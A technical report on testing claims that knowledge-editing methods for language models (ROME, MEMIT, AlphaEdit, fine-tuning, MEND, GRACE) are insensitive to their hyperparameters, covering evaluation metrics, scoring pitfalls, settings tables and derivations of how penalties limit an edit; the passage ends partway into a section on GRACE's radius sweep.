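# Hyperparameter sensitivity in knowledge editing: how to test a claim that a method is robust to its settings

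## What knowledge editing does and what a claim of insensitivity says

Knowledge editing is a group of techniques for changing what a language model outputs about particular facts without retraining it. Some of the factual information in a model's weights is wrong or out of date, and retraining a large model to correct one fact costs far too much, so these methods make a small, targeted change instead. Every method has hyperparameters, which are settings the user fixes before editing, such as which layer of the network to change or how heavily to penalize large changes. Papers that introduce a method often report that its results barely depend on these settings. That claim can describe quite different findings, so how far a user can rely on it depends on what the researchers meant and measured.

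### One edit, four kinds of method

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the method ROME, represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", GPT predicts "Seattle", so the triple is (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, for example with Paris. The new fact is deliberately false. An unedited model gives it a low probability, so if the model outputs "Paris" after the edit, the edit is the likely reason.

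*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) sorts the methods into four families. Locate-then-edit methods, such as ROME, compute a weight update by formula. They treat a layer as a store that returns a value (an output vector) for each key (the input vector that represents a subject), and solve for a change that makes the Space Needle's key return a value leading to "Paris". Two successors of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, recur in the literature on hyperparameter settings. MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers, and AlphaEdit confines the update to directions that should leave a sample of other facts unchanged.

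Fine-tuning methods train the model on the new fact with ordinary gradient updates, usually to a few selected weights. Meta-learning methods such as MEND first train a separate editor network to predict the weight change for each edit. Extension-based methods add memory and leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE, for instance, keeps a codebook of stored vectors and substitutes one when an input is close enough to a stored key.

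### How researchers score an edit

Edit success is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the edit prompt. Papers also call it reliability, efficacy or rewrite accuracy. Generalization is edit success on rephrasings, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Locality, or specificity, measures how well the model keeps its answers to unrelated prompts. For example, it should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. Portability covers consequences of the edit, so a model that now places the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. General ability is the edited model's score on ordinary benchmarks unrelated to the edits. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026), for example, averages scores on five such benchmarks, including school mathematics and multiple-choice exams.

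Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) define these scores precisely in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. Here f₀ is the original model and fₜ is the model after t edits. Edit success is the share of edit prompts for which the most probable answer under fₜ is the new object. Generalization and portability apply the same rule to rephrased prompts and to prompts about consequences, respectively. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts x for which fₜ(x) = f₀(x), whether or not that answer is true. Many papers instead score locality against a reference answer, which causes problems discussed later in this report.

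The two most widely used data sets are ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) and CounterFact. ZsRE consists of questions and answers, with rephrasings made by translating each question into another language and back. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built, holds 21,919 false facts like the Space Needle example, together with rephrasings and "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects for which the old object is correct.

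Under the original scoring rules, an edit succeeds on ZsRE only if the new object is the model's top answer. On CounterFact, it succeeds if the new object is more probable than the old one, for example if P[Paris] > P[Seattle]. A CounterFact edit can therefore succeed even when the model ranks an unrelated word above both cities.

Suppose an edit damages a model so badly that its output no longer depends on the prompt. Chance then determines whether the model gives Paris or Seattle the higher probability on each record, and over many records efficacy settles near 50%. The neighbourhood score counts the opposite ordering, so the two scores add up to about 100. This happens in real runs. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reports a CounterFact efficacy of 45.25 and a neighbourhood score of 55.24 after 2,000 edits to Gemma2-2B. On ZsRE, where the answer has to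 match, edit success was 0.43. The CounterFact efficacy alone looks like a partial success because it was 12.8 before editing.

They found the same pattern with longer runs. On the four models they tested at length, efficacy was between 97 and 100 after 2,000 edits, but between 48.2 and 49.3 after 5,000. A sweep (a set of runs that differ only in their settings) could return 48 or 49 every time after 5,000 edits, and a hurried reader would call the method stable.

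Readers can't be sure from a column's label which scoring rule was used. Jeong and colleagues score CounterFact by matching tokens, and in their runs AlphaEdit's edit success after 3,000 edits was 80.33 on Llama3-8B and 0.00 on Qwen2.5-7B. A weakness of token matching is that evaluators commonly combine it with teacher forcing, where they feed the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer while it predicts the next one, and cut the output at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues compared this practice with ordinary question answering, in which the model writes freely and stops on its own. Under these free-answer conditions, six methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with roughly 96% in the usual evaluations. In one of their controlled comparisons, letting Llama-3-8b stop by itself cut ROME's score from 0.954 to 0.478.

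### Settings, code and task

A claim of insensitivity concerns settings alone, but scores also move when the code changes or when the editing task does.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present *EasyEdit*, a software library that implements many of the methods. They treat the edited layers as hyperparameters, along with learning rates, step counts and penalty strengths. A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameter values, and the default is the configuration that ships with a method's code or that produced its main results. For Llama-2-7B, the library's default is to edit layer 5 with ROME and layers 4 to 8 with MEMIT.

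Implementation choices lie outside the configuration, but they can matter more than anything in it. ROME's published formula uses a key averaged over several random prefixes placed before the prompt. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Rebuilding ROME* that the released code used the averaged key in some places and the key of the bare prompt in others. With 5,000 CounterFact edits applied one after another to GPT-J, the original code reached an efficacy of 62.43, while a version that used the averaged key throughout reached 97.92. When they reset the model after every edit, the two versions scored 99.92 and 99.74, so this easier test gave almost no sign of the fault. Errors in scoring code can also mislead. Suresh and Hariharan at first got near-zero scores for Gemma2-2B on both benchmarks, partly because its tokenizer put a start-of-text token before each answer and shifted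 the positions the script read.

The editing task comprises the model, the data and the number of edits, along with the way the edits arrive. Wang and colleagues distinguish three arrangements:

- In single editing, the user makes one edit, scores the model and restores the original weights before the next edit.
- In batch editing, the user makes many edits at once, scores them and then restores the weights.
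- In sequential editing, the edits pile up on the same model, and scoring waits until the end.

Many "sequential" experiments combine batch and sequential editing by applying a series of batches, often of 100 edits each. The number of edits can determine whether editing succeeds. Ren and colleagues report that MEMIT's edit success on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.71 after 500 sequential edits and 0.00 after 1,000. Such a fall to zero is called collapse, a term that also covers chance-level or incoherent output.

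### Three meanings of "insensitive"

A user may have fifty labelled edits and want to edit a model that no paper has tested. Wang and colleagues timed ROME at 187.90 seconds for ten edits on a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters. At that rate, 1,000 edits take a little over five hours. Testing every combination of five values for each of three settings would mean 125 such runs, which would take nearly four weeks. Fifty edits are too few to separate the candidates well, because at a success rate of 90% the standard error is about four percentage points. The user has to rely on a published default, and a claim of insensitivity is the main assurance that it will work.

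The claim usually means that scores are flat near the default. *MetaKE* (2026) describes its method as "stable across a broad range of settings" after a sweep of two settings, varied one at a time, on three models. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that works through the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Its sweep multiplied each of two penalty weights by 100, and no component score moved by more than 3.3 points.

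A flat score is evidence that a method is insensitive to a setting only if the score can detect the setting's effects, and locality scores often miss much of them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, varied the weight of the penalty that MEMIT uses to protect unrelated facts from 150 to 1.5 million, each time making 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in one batch. CounterFact's neighbourhood score stayed between 87.1 and 89.7. However, when they measured how often the edited and unedited models ranked the same token first on unrelated prompts, agreement fell from 95.4% at the strongest penalty to 74.1% at the weakest. On ZsRE, agreement fell from 82.6% to 29.4%, while the usual token accuracy stayed between 39.4 and 43.4.

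A second meaning is that one configuration works for all models. A user with an untested model needs this version of the claim, and a sweep on a single model cannot establish it. Published configurations suggest that it often holds for some of a method's settings and fails for others. *SUIT* (2025) uses the same penalty weight, 0.3, on three models, but an energy threshold of 0.4 for LLaMA3 and 0.6 for GPT-J and Qwen2.5. Jeong and colleagues likewise keep their loss weights fixed across models but edit layer 22 in Llama3-8B and layer 6 in Qwen2.5-7B. One of the baselines in *LOKI* (2026) has a penalty weight of 1 on Llama-3 and Mistral and 10 on GPT-J.

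A method with little to tune can still use a setting inherited from earlier work. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) describes its method as "essentially hyperparameter-free regarding optimization tuning", which may well be fair for learning rates and penalty weights. But the method edits layers 4 to 8, a default taken from an earlier method, and the claim doesn't cover which layers to edit in a model of a different depth.

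The claim can also mean that no value in a stated range causes the model to collapse, even if scores vary considerably within that range. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) comes close to claiming this. It sweeps two settings of SPHERE, an add-on to MEMIT, with 3,000 sequential edits on LLaMA3-8B. The paper acknowledges that performance fluctuates, but calls the method robust because every configuration beat MEMIT without the add-on. If MEMIT alone has collapsed, however, a configuration can beat it and still be close to useless.

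A small experiment by Ren and colleagues shows that a method can be insensitive in one of these senses but not in another. They ran AlphaEdit with an L2 weight of 1 and of 10, keeping its other distinctive setting fixed. The L2 weight penalizes large updates. The table gives edit success in percent on ZsRE and on a second set of false facts drawn from Wikidata.

| Model and data | Single, L2 = 1 | Single, L2 = 10 | Sequential, L2 = 1 | Sequential, L2 = 10 |
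| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, ZsRE | 39.82 | 51.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7B, Wikidata | 55.18 | 55.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ZsRE | 86.55 | 64.95 | 37.20 | 66.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wikidata | 64.96 | 44.93 | 0.00 | 19.79 |

On Llama-2 with the Wikidata facts, a tenfold change in the weight moves single-edit success by only 0.3 points. In sequential editing, both values give the same success because the model collapses under both, so a flat result does not rule out collapse. Llama-3.1 on ZsRE does not collapse at either value, but raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowers success by 21.6 points in single editing and raises it by 29.5 in sequential editing. The better value therefore depends on which kind of editing is used. On the Wikidata facts, a weight of 1 reduces Llama-3.1's sequential success to zero, so a range that is safe on one data set may not be safe on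 another.

No single configuration in the table works for both models in sequential editing. From this and similar failures on Mistral, Ren and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit has a "fundamental incompatibility or instability" with these models. Testing two values of one setting gives only weak evidence of a fundamental incompatibility, because a third value or different layers might have worked on Llama-2. Two values are enough to refute a claim that the setting doesn't matter, since one large difference in results is sufficient.

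## Listing the settings of methods that compute a weight update

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit follow broadly the same algorithm, which *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) describes as fine-tuning in two steps. Gradient descent first finds an output vector that would make the model state the new fact, without changing any weights. A least-squares formula then gives the weight change that makes a layer return that vector. A setting's effect depends on which step uses it. Papers mostly sweep the second step's settings, but the first step has more settings and determines how large a change the second must make.

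### Stage one: the search for a target value

The code first computes the key. For the Space Needle edit, it reads the input to the edited layer at the last token of the subject's name. This vector depends on the text before the name, so the code averages it over random prefixes. Meng and colleagues used twenty prefixes for ROME, ten of five tokens and ten of ten. Their tests show that the number of prefixes hardly matters for ROME as long as there are some. The overall score (the harmonic mean of edit success, generalization and locality) was 86.1 with no prefix and 89.2 with twenty. Adding ten prefixes of fifty tokens gave 89.3, and using sixty short prefixes gave 89.2.

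Next comes the value. The search looks for a shift δ to add to a starting vector h. In ROME, h is the output of the edited layer. In MEMIT, it is the hidden state at the last of several edited layers. The code minimizes a sum of three terms:

loss = average of −log P[new object | prefix + prompt] + (KL weight) × KL + (weight decay) × ‖δ‖ / ‖h‖²

The average runs over the prefixes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction for "Space Needle is a" has moved from the original model's, so its weight controls how strongly the search preserves the original prediction of what the subject is. Weight decay penalizes large shifts. The probabilities come from the loss layer, which is normally the model's last. A user who copies a configuration to a deeper model without changing the loss layer will fit the target to a layer that does not produce the model's answers.

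The published defaults for the two penalties differ between sources. The ROME paper gives a KL weight of 100 and a weight decay of 0.0015. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, lists the defaults in ROME's released code as 0.0625 and 0.5, respectively. The KL weights differ by a factor of 1,600 and the decay weights by a factor of more than 300. Part of the gap may come from different ways of scaling the terms, but a sweep centred on the printed values could miss the range the code normally uses. MEMIT's published objective leaves out both penalties, yet *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists 0.5 and 0.0625 for it as well, so the configuration file is a better guide to these settings than the paper.

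The number of steps and the learning rate determine how far the search can go. ROME takes at most 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.5, and stops early if the loss falls to 0.05. Even with both penalties at zero, a loss that low requires a probability of about 95% for the new object. The decay term can also prevent early stopping. If h has length 5 and δ has three quarters of that length, the decay term alone is 0.5 × 3.75 / 25 = 0.075. The loss then stays above 0.05 while δ is that long, and the search uses all its steps.

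The code for both ROME and MEMIT also applies a norm clamp, which shortens δ whenever its length exceeds a fixed fraction of the length of h. For MEMIT, the fraction is 0.75 on GPT-J and 0.3 on GPT-NeoX. The clamp interacts with the learning rate because the code uses the Adam optimizer, whose first step moves every coordinate by roughly the learning rate. GPT-J's hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, so at a rate of 0.5 the first step has length 0.5 × √4096 = 32. If h is shorter than about 43, that step alone exceeds the clamp's limit. Later steps can then change the direction of δ but cannot lengthen it, and raising the learning rate has little effect on its size.

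### Stage two: solving for the weight change

The second stage needs some record of what the layer already stores. Nobody has a list of all the keys for a model's existing facts, so the methods run ordinary text through the model and compute C, the average of kkᵀ over the keys that this text produces. C is large in directions that ordinary text uses heavily. ROME's update for one edit, with W the layer's original weights and v the target value, is

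Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying Δ by k gives v − Wk, so the edited layer maps k to exactly v, the value from stage one. C determines only which other keys the update affects, and multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the update. ROME therefore has no strength setting in this stage.

MEMIT gives up exactness so that it can write many facts at once. It stacks the new keys as columns of K₁ and the target values as columns of V₁, and minimizes the error on the new facts plus a penalty for changing the layer's outputs on old keys. The solution is

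Δ = R K₁ᵀ (λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁

The covariance weight λ controls how strongly MEMIT penalizes disturbing old facts. Meng and colleagues, who introduced the method, give 15,000 as a typical value. In their sweep on GPT-J, locality and fluency rose steadily with λ while edit success and generalization fell, and the combined score peaked near 10,000. This trade-off is hard to reconcile with any later claim that λ doesn't matter in general.

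In their study of AlphaEdit, Suresh and Hariharan write MEMIT's penalty as λI, where I is the identity matrix, instead of λC. They describe λ as a term for numerical stability and say that MEMIT has no term protecting existing knowledge, but in the original derivation λC is that term. The difference affects which values to sweep, because a stabilizing constant is normally set to a tiny value and left untuned, while MEMIT's λ should be in the thousands.

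λ also means different things in other papers. In the ROME paper, it is the weight on the KL term. Gupta and colleagues multiply a sum over old keys by λ, while MEMIT multiplies an average, so with 100,000 keys a λ of 1 in their notation is equivalent to a λ of 100,000 in MEMIT's.

The sample size used to estimate C is usually quoted as 100,000. The ROME paper describes 100,000 key vectors, and the MEMIT paper 100,000 samples of Wikitext. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, by Gupta, Lu and colleagues, reports that MEMIT's original estimate used about 44 million vectors per edited layer, or some 440 for each of the 100,000 texts. Computing them for GPT-J took 36 hours on one GPU. An estimate of C from n vectors has rank at most n, so C cannot be invertible with fewer vectors than a key has entries, which is 16,384 for GPT-J. Above that limit, more text mainly reduces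 noise in C, and the setting may well be harmless over a wide range, though few users have the compute to check the upper end.

MEMIT also spreads the update over several layers, which it edits in ascending order. At layer l, the update aims to close a fraction 1/(L − l + 1) of the remaining gap, where L is the last edited layer. With six layers, this is a sixth of the gap at the first layer, a fifth of the remainder at the second, and all of the remainder at the last. The code recomputes the activations after each layer, so later layers can make up for any shortfall in earlier ones.

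AlphaEdit replaces the price on disturbing old facts with a restriction on direction. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect 100,000 old keys as the columns of a matrix K₀, compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, and keep only those whose eigenvalues are close to zero. These are directions that the old keys barely use. The matrix P projects onto them, and the update becomes

Δ = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + L2 · I)⁻¹

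Here Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits in a sequence. The published formula fixes the L2 coefficient at 1, but implementations let users change it, and the experiment by Ren and colleagues showed how much results can differ between coefficients of 1 and 10.

Eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, so AlphaEdit needs a null-space threshold below which an eigenvalue counts as zero. Fang and colleagues use 10⁻². Their proof that edits leave old facts unchanged holds only at a threshold of zero. For a positive threshold τ, the squared changes in output, summed over all the sampled keys, are at most τ‖Δ‖². Protection therefore depends on both AlphaEdit settings, the threshold τ and L2, which limits ‖Δ‖². The threshold is also an absolute number, so its effect depends on the scale of the keys and on whether the code sums or averages over them. Averaging over 100,000 keys divides every eigenvalue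 by 100,000, so far more directions fall below the same 10⁻² threshold.

Fang and colleagues also list a λ for each model, 20,000 for GPT-2 XL and 15,000 for the other two. AlphaEdit's formula has no λ, so these values presumably belong to the MEMIT baseline. If the code follows the formula, a sweep of λ would leave AlphaEdit's results unchanged, and a careless author could report that as robustness.

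### The list

The defaults below come from the papers that introduced the methods. Those for ROME's penalties also draw on the code values listed in the MEMIT paper. Most entries in the last two columns follow from the loss and the formulas, and only those for the prefixes and λ are supported by measurements in those papers.

| Setting | Job | Usual default | Too low | Too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
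| Context prefixes | Average the key and the loss over contexts | 20 in ROME | Edit depends on its exact context | Slower, with little gain |
| Steps | Limit the search for the value | 20 in ROME; 20 or 25 in MEMIT and AlphaEdit | Target does not yet produce the new object | Target overfits the edit prompt |
| Learning rate | Set the length of each step | 0.5; 0.1 in AlphaEdit on Llama3-8B | Search ends short | Search overshoots and runs into the clamp |
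| KL weight | Protect what the model takes the subject to be | 0.0625 in code; 100 in the ROME paper | Other facts about the subject drift | Search resists the new object |
| Weight decay | Discourage long shifts | 0.5 in code; 0.0015 in the ROME paper | Larger shifts than the edit needs | Target does not produce the new object |
| Norm clamp | Cap the shift relative to the hidden state | MEMIT: 0.75 on GPT-J, 0.3 on GPT-NeoX | Edit fails whatever λ is | Oversized targets |
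| Loss layer | Supply the probabilities in the loss | Last layer | Target fits an intermediate layer | No layer beyond the last |
| Edited layers | Choose where to write | ROME: 5 on GPT-J; MEMIT: 3–8 on GPT-J; AlphaEdit: 4–8 on Llama3-8B | See the next section but one | See the next section but one |
| Covariance weight λ | Price changes to old facts (MEMIT) | 15,000 on GPT-J; 20,000 on GPT-NeoX | Unrelated answers change | Layer writes only part of the new fact |
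| Covariance sample | Estimate C | 100,000; 50,000 in MEMIT on GPT-NeoX | C is noisy or has no inverse | Days of computation |
| Null-space threshold | Decide which directions count as unused (AlphaEdit) | 10⁻² | Little room to write the edit | Old facts lose their protection |
| L2 coefficient | Penalize large updates (AlphaEdit) | 1 in the formula | Large updates that build up in a sequence | Layer writes only part of the new fact |

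### How much of the intended change an edit achieves

According to the table, a high λ or L2 leaves an edit partly written. For one edit at one layer, the closed-form solutions give the exact fraction of the edit that is written.

Write r = v − Wk for the intended change in the layer's output. MEMIT's update is then Δ = r kᵀ(λC + kkᵀ)⁻¹, and the output for k actually moves by Δk. That is r multiplied by the number kᵀ(λC + kkᵀ)⁻¹k, which is the achieved share. To find it, set s = kᵀC⁻¹k and multiply λC + kkᵀ by the vector C⁻¹k. The result is λk + sk, or (λ + s)k. Hence (λC + kkᵀ)⁻¹k = C⁻¹k / (λ + s), and multiplying by kᵀ from the left gives

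share achieved by MEMIT = s / (s + λ)

The same steps work for the first AlphaEdit edit, when Kₚ is still empty. Multiplying kkᵀP + L2 · I by k gives (‖Pk‖² + L2)k, because kᵀPk equals ‖Pk‖² for a projection. So

share achieved by AlphaEdit = ‖Pk‖² / (‖Pk‖² + L2)

If ‖Pk‖² is 10, the layer makes 10/11 (91%) of the intended change when L2 is 1, and 50% when L2 is 10.

Kₚ also limits later edits in a sequence. If an earlier edit had the same key, as when a user changes two facts about one subject, the share for the second edit is 10 / (10 + 10 + L2), which is 48% at L2 = 1 and 33% at L2 = 10. The coefficient matters less here than on the first edit because the earlier key already reduces the update.

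For MEMIT, you can estimate s without running anything. Averaged over the keys that went into C, kᵀC⁻¹k equals the number of entries in a key, since the average is the trace of C⁻¹C. A GPT-J key has 16,384 entries, so at the default λ of 15,000, a key with average s gets 16,384 / 31,384 of its change, or 52%. GPT-NeoX has wider keys, with 24,576 entries, and its default λ of 20,000 gives 55%, so the two defaults have almost the same strength. GPT-2 XL, with 6,400 entries and the λ of 20,000 that Fang and colleagues list, gets only 24%. Real shares will differ from these because the last tokens of subject names are not typical tokens and because edits in one batch affect each other. The estimate is still good enough to show whether a proposed range of λ is near the region where changing λ affects the edits.

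The probabilities that Gupta and colleagues measured for edited facts are consistent with this account. They compared MEMIT with EMMET, a batch version of ROME that keeps ROME's exact constraint and so has a share of 100%. On Llama3-8B, the edited model gave the new object an average probability of 0.99 with EMMET and 0.77 with MEMIT. MEMIT was also lower on Llama2-7B and GPT2-XL. AlphaEdit scored 0.75 on Llama3-8B but matched EMMET's 0.98 on GPT2-XL. The methods differ in other ways, so these results don't cleanly test the formula.

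### Flat ranges and unequal strengths

Both shares have the form x / (x + penalty). When the penalty is much smaller than x, the share stays close to 100%, so a sweep confined to that range looks flat. On GPT-J, with s at 16,384, a λ of 10 gives 99.9% and a λ of 1,000 gives 94%. A researcher could increase λ a hundredfold, see little change in edit success, and report that the method is insensitive to λ. Increasing λ further to 150,000 would reduce the share to 10%.

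Edit success adds a second flat region because it depends only on whether the new object ranks highest. Stage one usually overshoots that goal, as the 95% stopping rule shows, so half of the intended change may be enough for the edit to succeed. In that case, edit success stays near 100% as the share of the intended change achieved falls from 90% to 50%, and drops only below 50%. A plot of the new object's probability, or of Δk measured against r, would show the decline much earlier.

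The formulas also explain why the same L2 coefficient can be mild on one model and severe on another. If a second model's keys are a third as long and P keeps the same share of the key, its ‖Pk‖² is 10/9, or about 1.1. The achieved share is then 53% at L2 = 1 and 10% at L2 = 10, compared with 91% and 50% for the first model. A fair comparison across models would fix the ratio of L2 to the typical ‖Pk‖², which takes a few minutes to measure on a sample of subjects.

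MEMIT is less prone to this problem. If every key in a model doubles in length, C grows fourfold, C⁻¹ shrinks to a quarter, and s stays the same. MEMIT's λ therefore depends on the width of the keys and on how unusual the subject's key is, but not on the keys' scale. With the λI penalty that Suresh and Hariharan print, the share would be ‖k‖² / (‖k‖² + λ), which does depend on scale. Whether the penalty uses C or I thus affects which cross-model problems one should expect.

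### Settings that mask each other

An edit shifts the hidden state by roughly the achieved share times the length of the target shift, and the clamp limits that length. An invented example shows how this can hide the effect of λ. Suppose the model gives the new object once its hidden state has moved by 0.4 of its own length in the direction of δ, the search always pushes δ up to the clamp, and a single layer makes the whole edit with s at 16,384.

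With a clamp of 0.3, the edit fails at every λ, since even a share of 100% delivers only 0.3. With a clamp of 0.75, the layer needs a share of 53%, so the edit succeeds up to a λ of about 14,300. With a clamp of 1.5, the layer needs only 27%, which raises the limit to about 45,000. In a sweep of λ from 1,000 to 40,000, the edit would therefore always fail with a clamp of 0.3 and always succeed with a clamp of 1.5, so λ's effect on this edit would be visible only with a clamp of 0.75.

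The number of edited layers matters in the same way. Assume for simplicity that a change written at one layer arrives at the last edited layer intact. If every layer makes half the change MEMIT assigns to it, editing one layer closes 50% of the gap, while editing six closes 77%. Spreading an edit over more layers therefore makes it less sensitive to λ, whether or not those layers are good places to write.

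AlphaEdit's two settings overlap even more directly. The threshold determines how many directions P keeps and therefore ‖Pk‖², and the effect of L2 depends only on its size relative to ‖Pk‖². Raising the threshold and lowering L2 both strengthen the edit, so a user can offset a change in one by adjusting the other with little change in edit success, though the two settings may harm locality differently.

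Published configurations rarely let readers separate such effects. For its MEMIT baseline, *Joint Knowledge Editing* uses a λ of 15,000 and a clamp of 0.75 on GPT-J, compared with 4,000 and 0.9 on LLaMA. On LLaMA it also edits different layers and uses lower numerical precision. The lower λ and the looser clamp both tend to make edits stronger. LLaMA may have needed both, but we can't determine that from these two configurations because λ, the clamp, the layers and the precision all differ.

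### Cures that add settings

Some instability comes from the search, and Gupta and colleagues propose stopping it sooner to remove that instability. Unedited Llama3-8B assigns an average probability of 0.49 to facts it already recalls, while the three methods produce probabilities of 0.75 to 0.99 for edited facts. Gupta and colleagues interpret this gap as overfitting and propose most-probable early stopping, which ends gradient descent as soon as the new object is the most probable token after every prefixed prompt used in the search. This lowered the average probability of an edited fact on Llama3-8B to 0.33 for AlphaEdit and 0.61 for EMMET.

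After 10,000 sequential edits in batches of 100, early stopping raised AlphaEdit's edit success on Llama3-8B from 72.7 to 88.4 and its overall score from 61.9 to 72.8, and reduced the time per edit from 9.4 seconds to 3.4. Without early stopping, MEMIT on the same model had an edit success of 49.7 and a neighbourhood score of 51.3, both near chance, as is typical of a collapsed model. Early stopping raised MEMIT's edit success to 65.8, but its neighbourhood score stayed near chance at 50.3.

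Early stopping changes how settings already on the list affect the edit. Most searches never reach the maximum number of steps, which is enough to make a sweep of it look flat. The prefixes matter more, because the search now continues until every one of them gives the new object. ROME's test, in which twenty prefixes did as well as sixty, is weak evidence about a method where each added prefix can delay the stop. λ and L2 probably matter more too, because a target that only just puts the new object on top leaves no margin, so a layer that achieves half of the change may no longer be enough.

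The second source of instability is the growing norm of the edited matrices. After 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B, the norm was more than ten times its original value under MEMIT and about twice that value under AlphaEdit. Larger matrices produce larger outputs, which outweigh the contributions of other layers. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a norm constraint to the least-squares objective. Their combined method, ENCORE, made 10,000 sequential edits without lowering scores on the downstream benchmarks.

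Someone has to choose the strength of such a limit. In its simplest form, the limit is a penalty μ‖Δ‖², which adds μI to the matrix that MEMIT inverts. By the same derivation as before, the achieved share becomes t / (1 + t), with t = kᵀ(λC + μI)⁻¹k. When μ is zero, this is MEMIT's formula. When μ is large compared with λC, the share hardly depends on λ, and the method will pass a sweep of λ that it would have failed without the penalty. The share depends on μ instead, and μ has the same problem with key scale as AlphaEdit, because the identity matrix does not scale with the keys as C does.

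## Listing the settings of fine-tuning, trained editors and added memories

Most of the settings of fine-tuning, trained editors and added memories are those of ordinary training. These methods have no λ or null-space threshold because they don't solve for a weight change by formula. Added memories also need a rule for when a stored edit applies, and the settings of that rule transfer badly between models.

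### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the user chooses a learning rate, a number of steps, a batch size and the weights to train. Many implementations add a norm bound, which caps how far any single weight may move from its original value. The outcome also depends on which layer holds the trained weights and on the order of the edits during training.

Published learning rates differ widely. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, tried six rates between 1.0 and 0.00001 on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found 0.01 best for fine-tuning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, tried 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.0005 on models of six or seven billion parameters and kept 0.0005. Since that was the highest rate they tried, a higher one might have done better.

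With 50 steps at that rate and a norm bound, fine-tuning reached an edit success of 0.57 and a locality of 0.96 after one ZsRE edit to LLaMA-2-7B. A second fine-tuning baseline in the same paper, with a rate of 0.01 and no bound, reached an edit success of 0.96 and a locality of 0.02. It also penalized changes to weights that mattered to past edits, but there are no past edits at the first edit, so the gap probably comes from the ordinary training settings.

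The learning rate and the norm bound can each keep changes to the other from having much effect, much as ROME's clamp can do to the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0005, 50 Adam steps can move a weight by at most about 0.025, so a bound above that has no effect. With a bound below 0.0005, most weights reach the limit on the first step, and raising the learning rate changes little. The WISE paper's list of training settings includes the learning rate and the number of steps but not the bound, so readers can't tell which case applies.

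Batch size affects how much training an edit receives. Training on 100 edits one at a time, with 50 steps each, makes 5,000 weight updates, while training on all 100 as one batch for 50 steps makes only 50.

LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them, which introduces two more settings, a rank and a scale. In *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026) set both to 16 and trained for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.00005.

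### Trained editors

MEND's main settings control how its editor network is trained. They are the learning rate, training length, stopping rule, layers to edit and weight on leaving unrelated answers unchanged. Wang, Li and colleagues trained the network at a learning rate of 0.0001 for up to 100,000 iterations, with early stopping at 30,000. Zhu and colleagues used a rate of 0.05, 500 times as high, and a single pass over the training edits.

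A trained editor learns from one model's gradients, and its inputs and outputs have the dimensions of that model's layers, so a user has to train a new editor for each model. Testing five values of one training setting on three models takes fifteen training runs before the first test edit.

The training data also matter. ZsRE supplies 163,196 training records, whereas Wang, Li and colleagues could set aside only 306 for a data set of hallucinated biographies. Hartvigsen and colleagues allowed no separate training set and trained the editor on the incoming edits. So results labelled "MEND" in different papers can come from editors trained on very different data.

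### How GRACE stores and applies an edit

GRACE attaches a codebook to one layer. Each entry holds a key, a value, a radius and the corrected answer. The key is the vector that enters the layer when the model reads the edit prompt. The value is an output vector trained by gradient descent to produce the corrected answer. A later prompt triggers the nearest entry only if the distance between its vector and that entry's key is smaller than the entry's radius.

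The main setting is the initial radius ε. When a new edit arrives, let d be the distance from its vector to the nearest key and εᵢ that key's current radius. The published algorithm then follows one of three rules:

- Add: if the codebook is empty or d > εᵢ + ε, GRACE creates an entry with radius ε.
- Expand: if d ≤ εᵢ + ε and the nearest entry has the same answer, GRACE creates no entry and raises the existing radius to εᵢ + ε.
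- Split: if d ≤ εᵢ + ε and the answers differ, GRACE creates an entry and sets both radii to d/2.

Hartvigsen and colleagues call ε "the sole parameter in GRACE", but they also searched over three other choices: the edited block, the starting point for training the value, and the tokens whose vectors the value replaces. Replacing only the last input token's vector worked best at block 2 but did worse than the alternatives at block 7. Training the value adds two more settings, a learning rate of 1.0 and 100 steps.

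### The sweep of radius and block

They swept ε and the edited block on a T5 model with 60 million parameters, using 1,000 ZsRE questions with ten rephrasings each. They drew the edits from a random half of the rephrasings and tested generalization on the other half. Each run made 3,000 edits.

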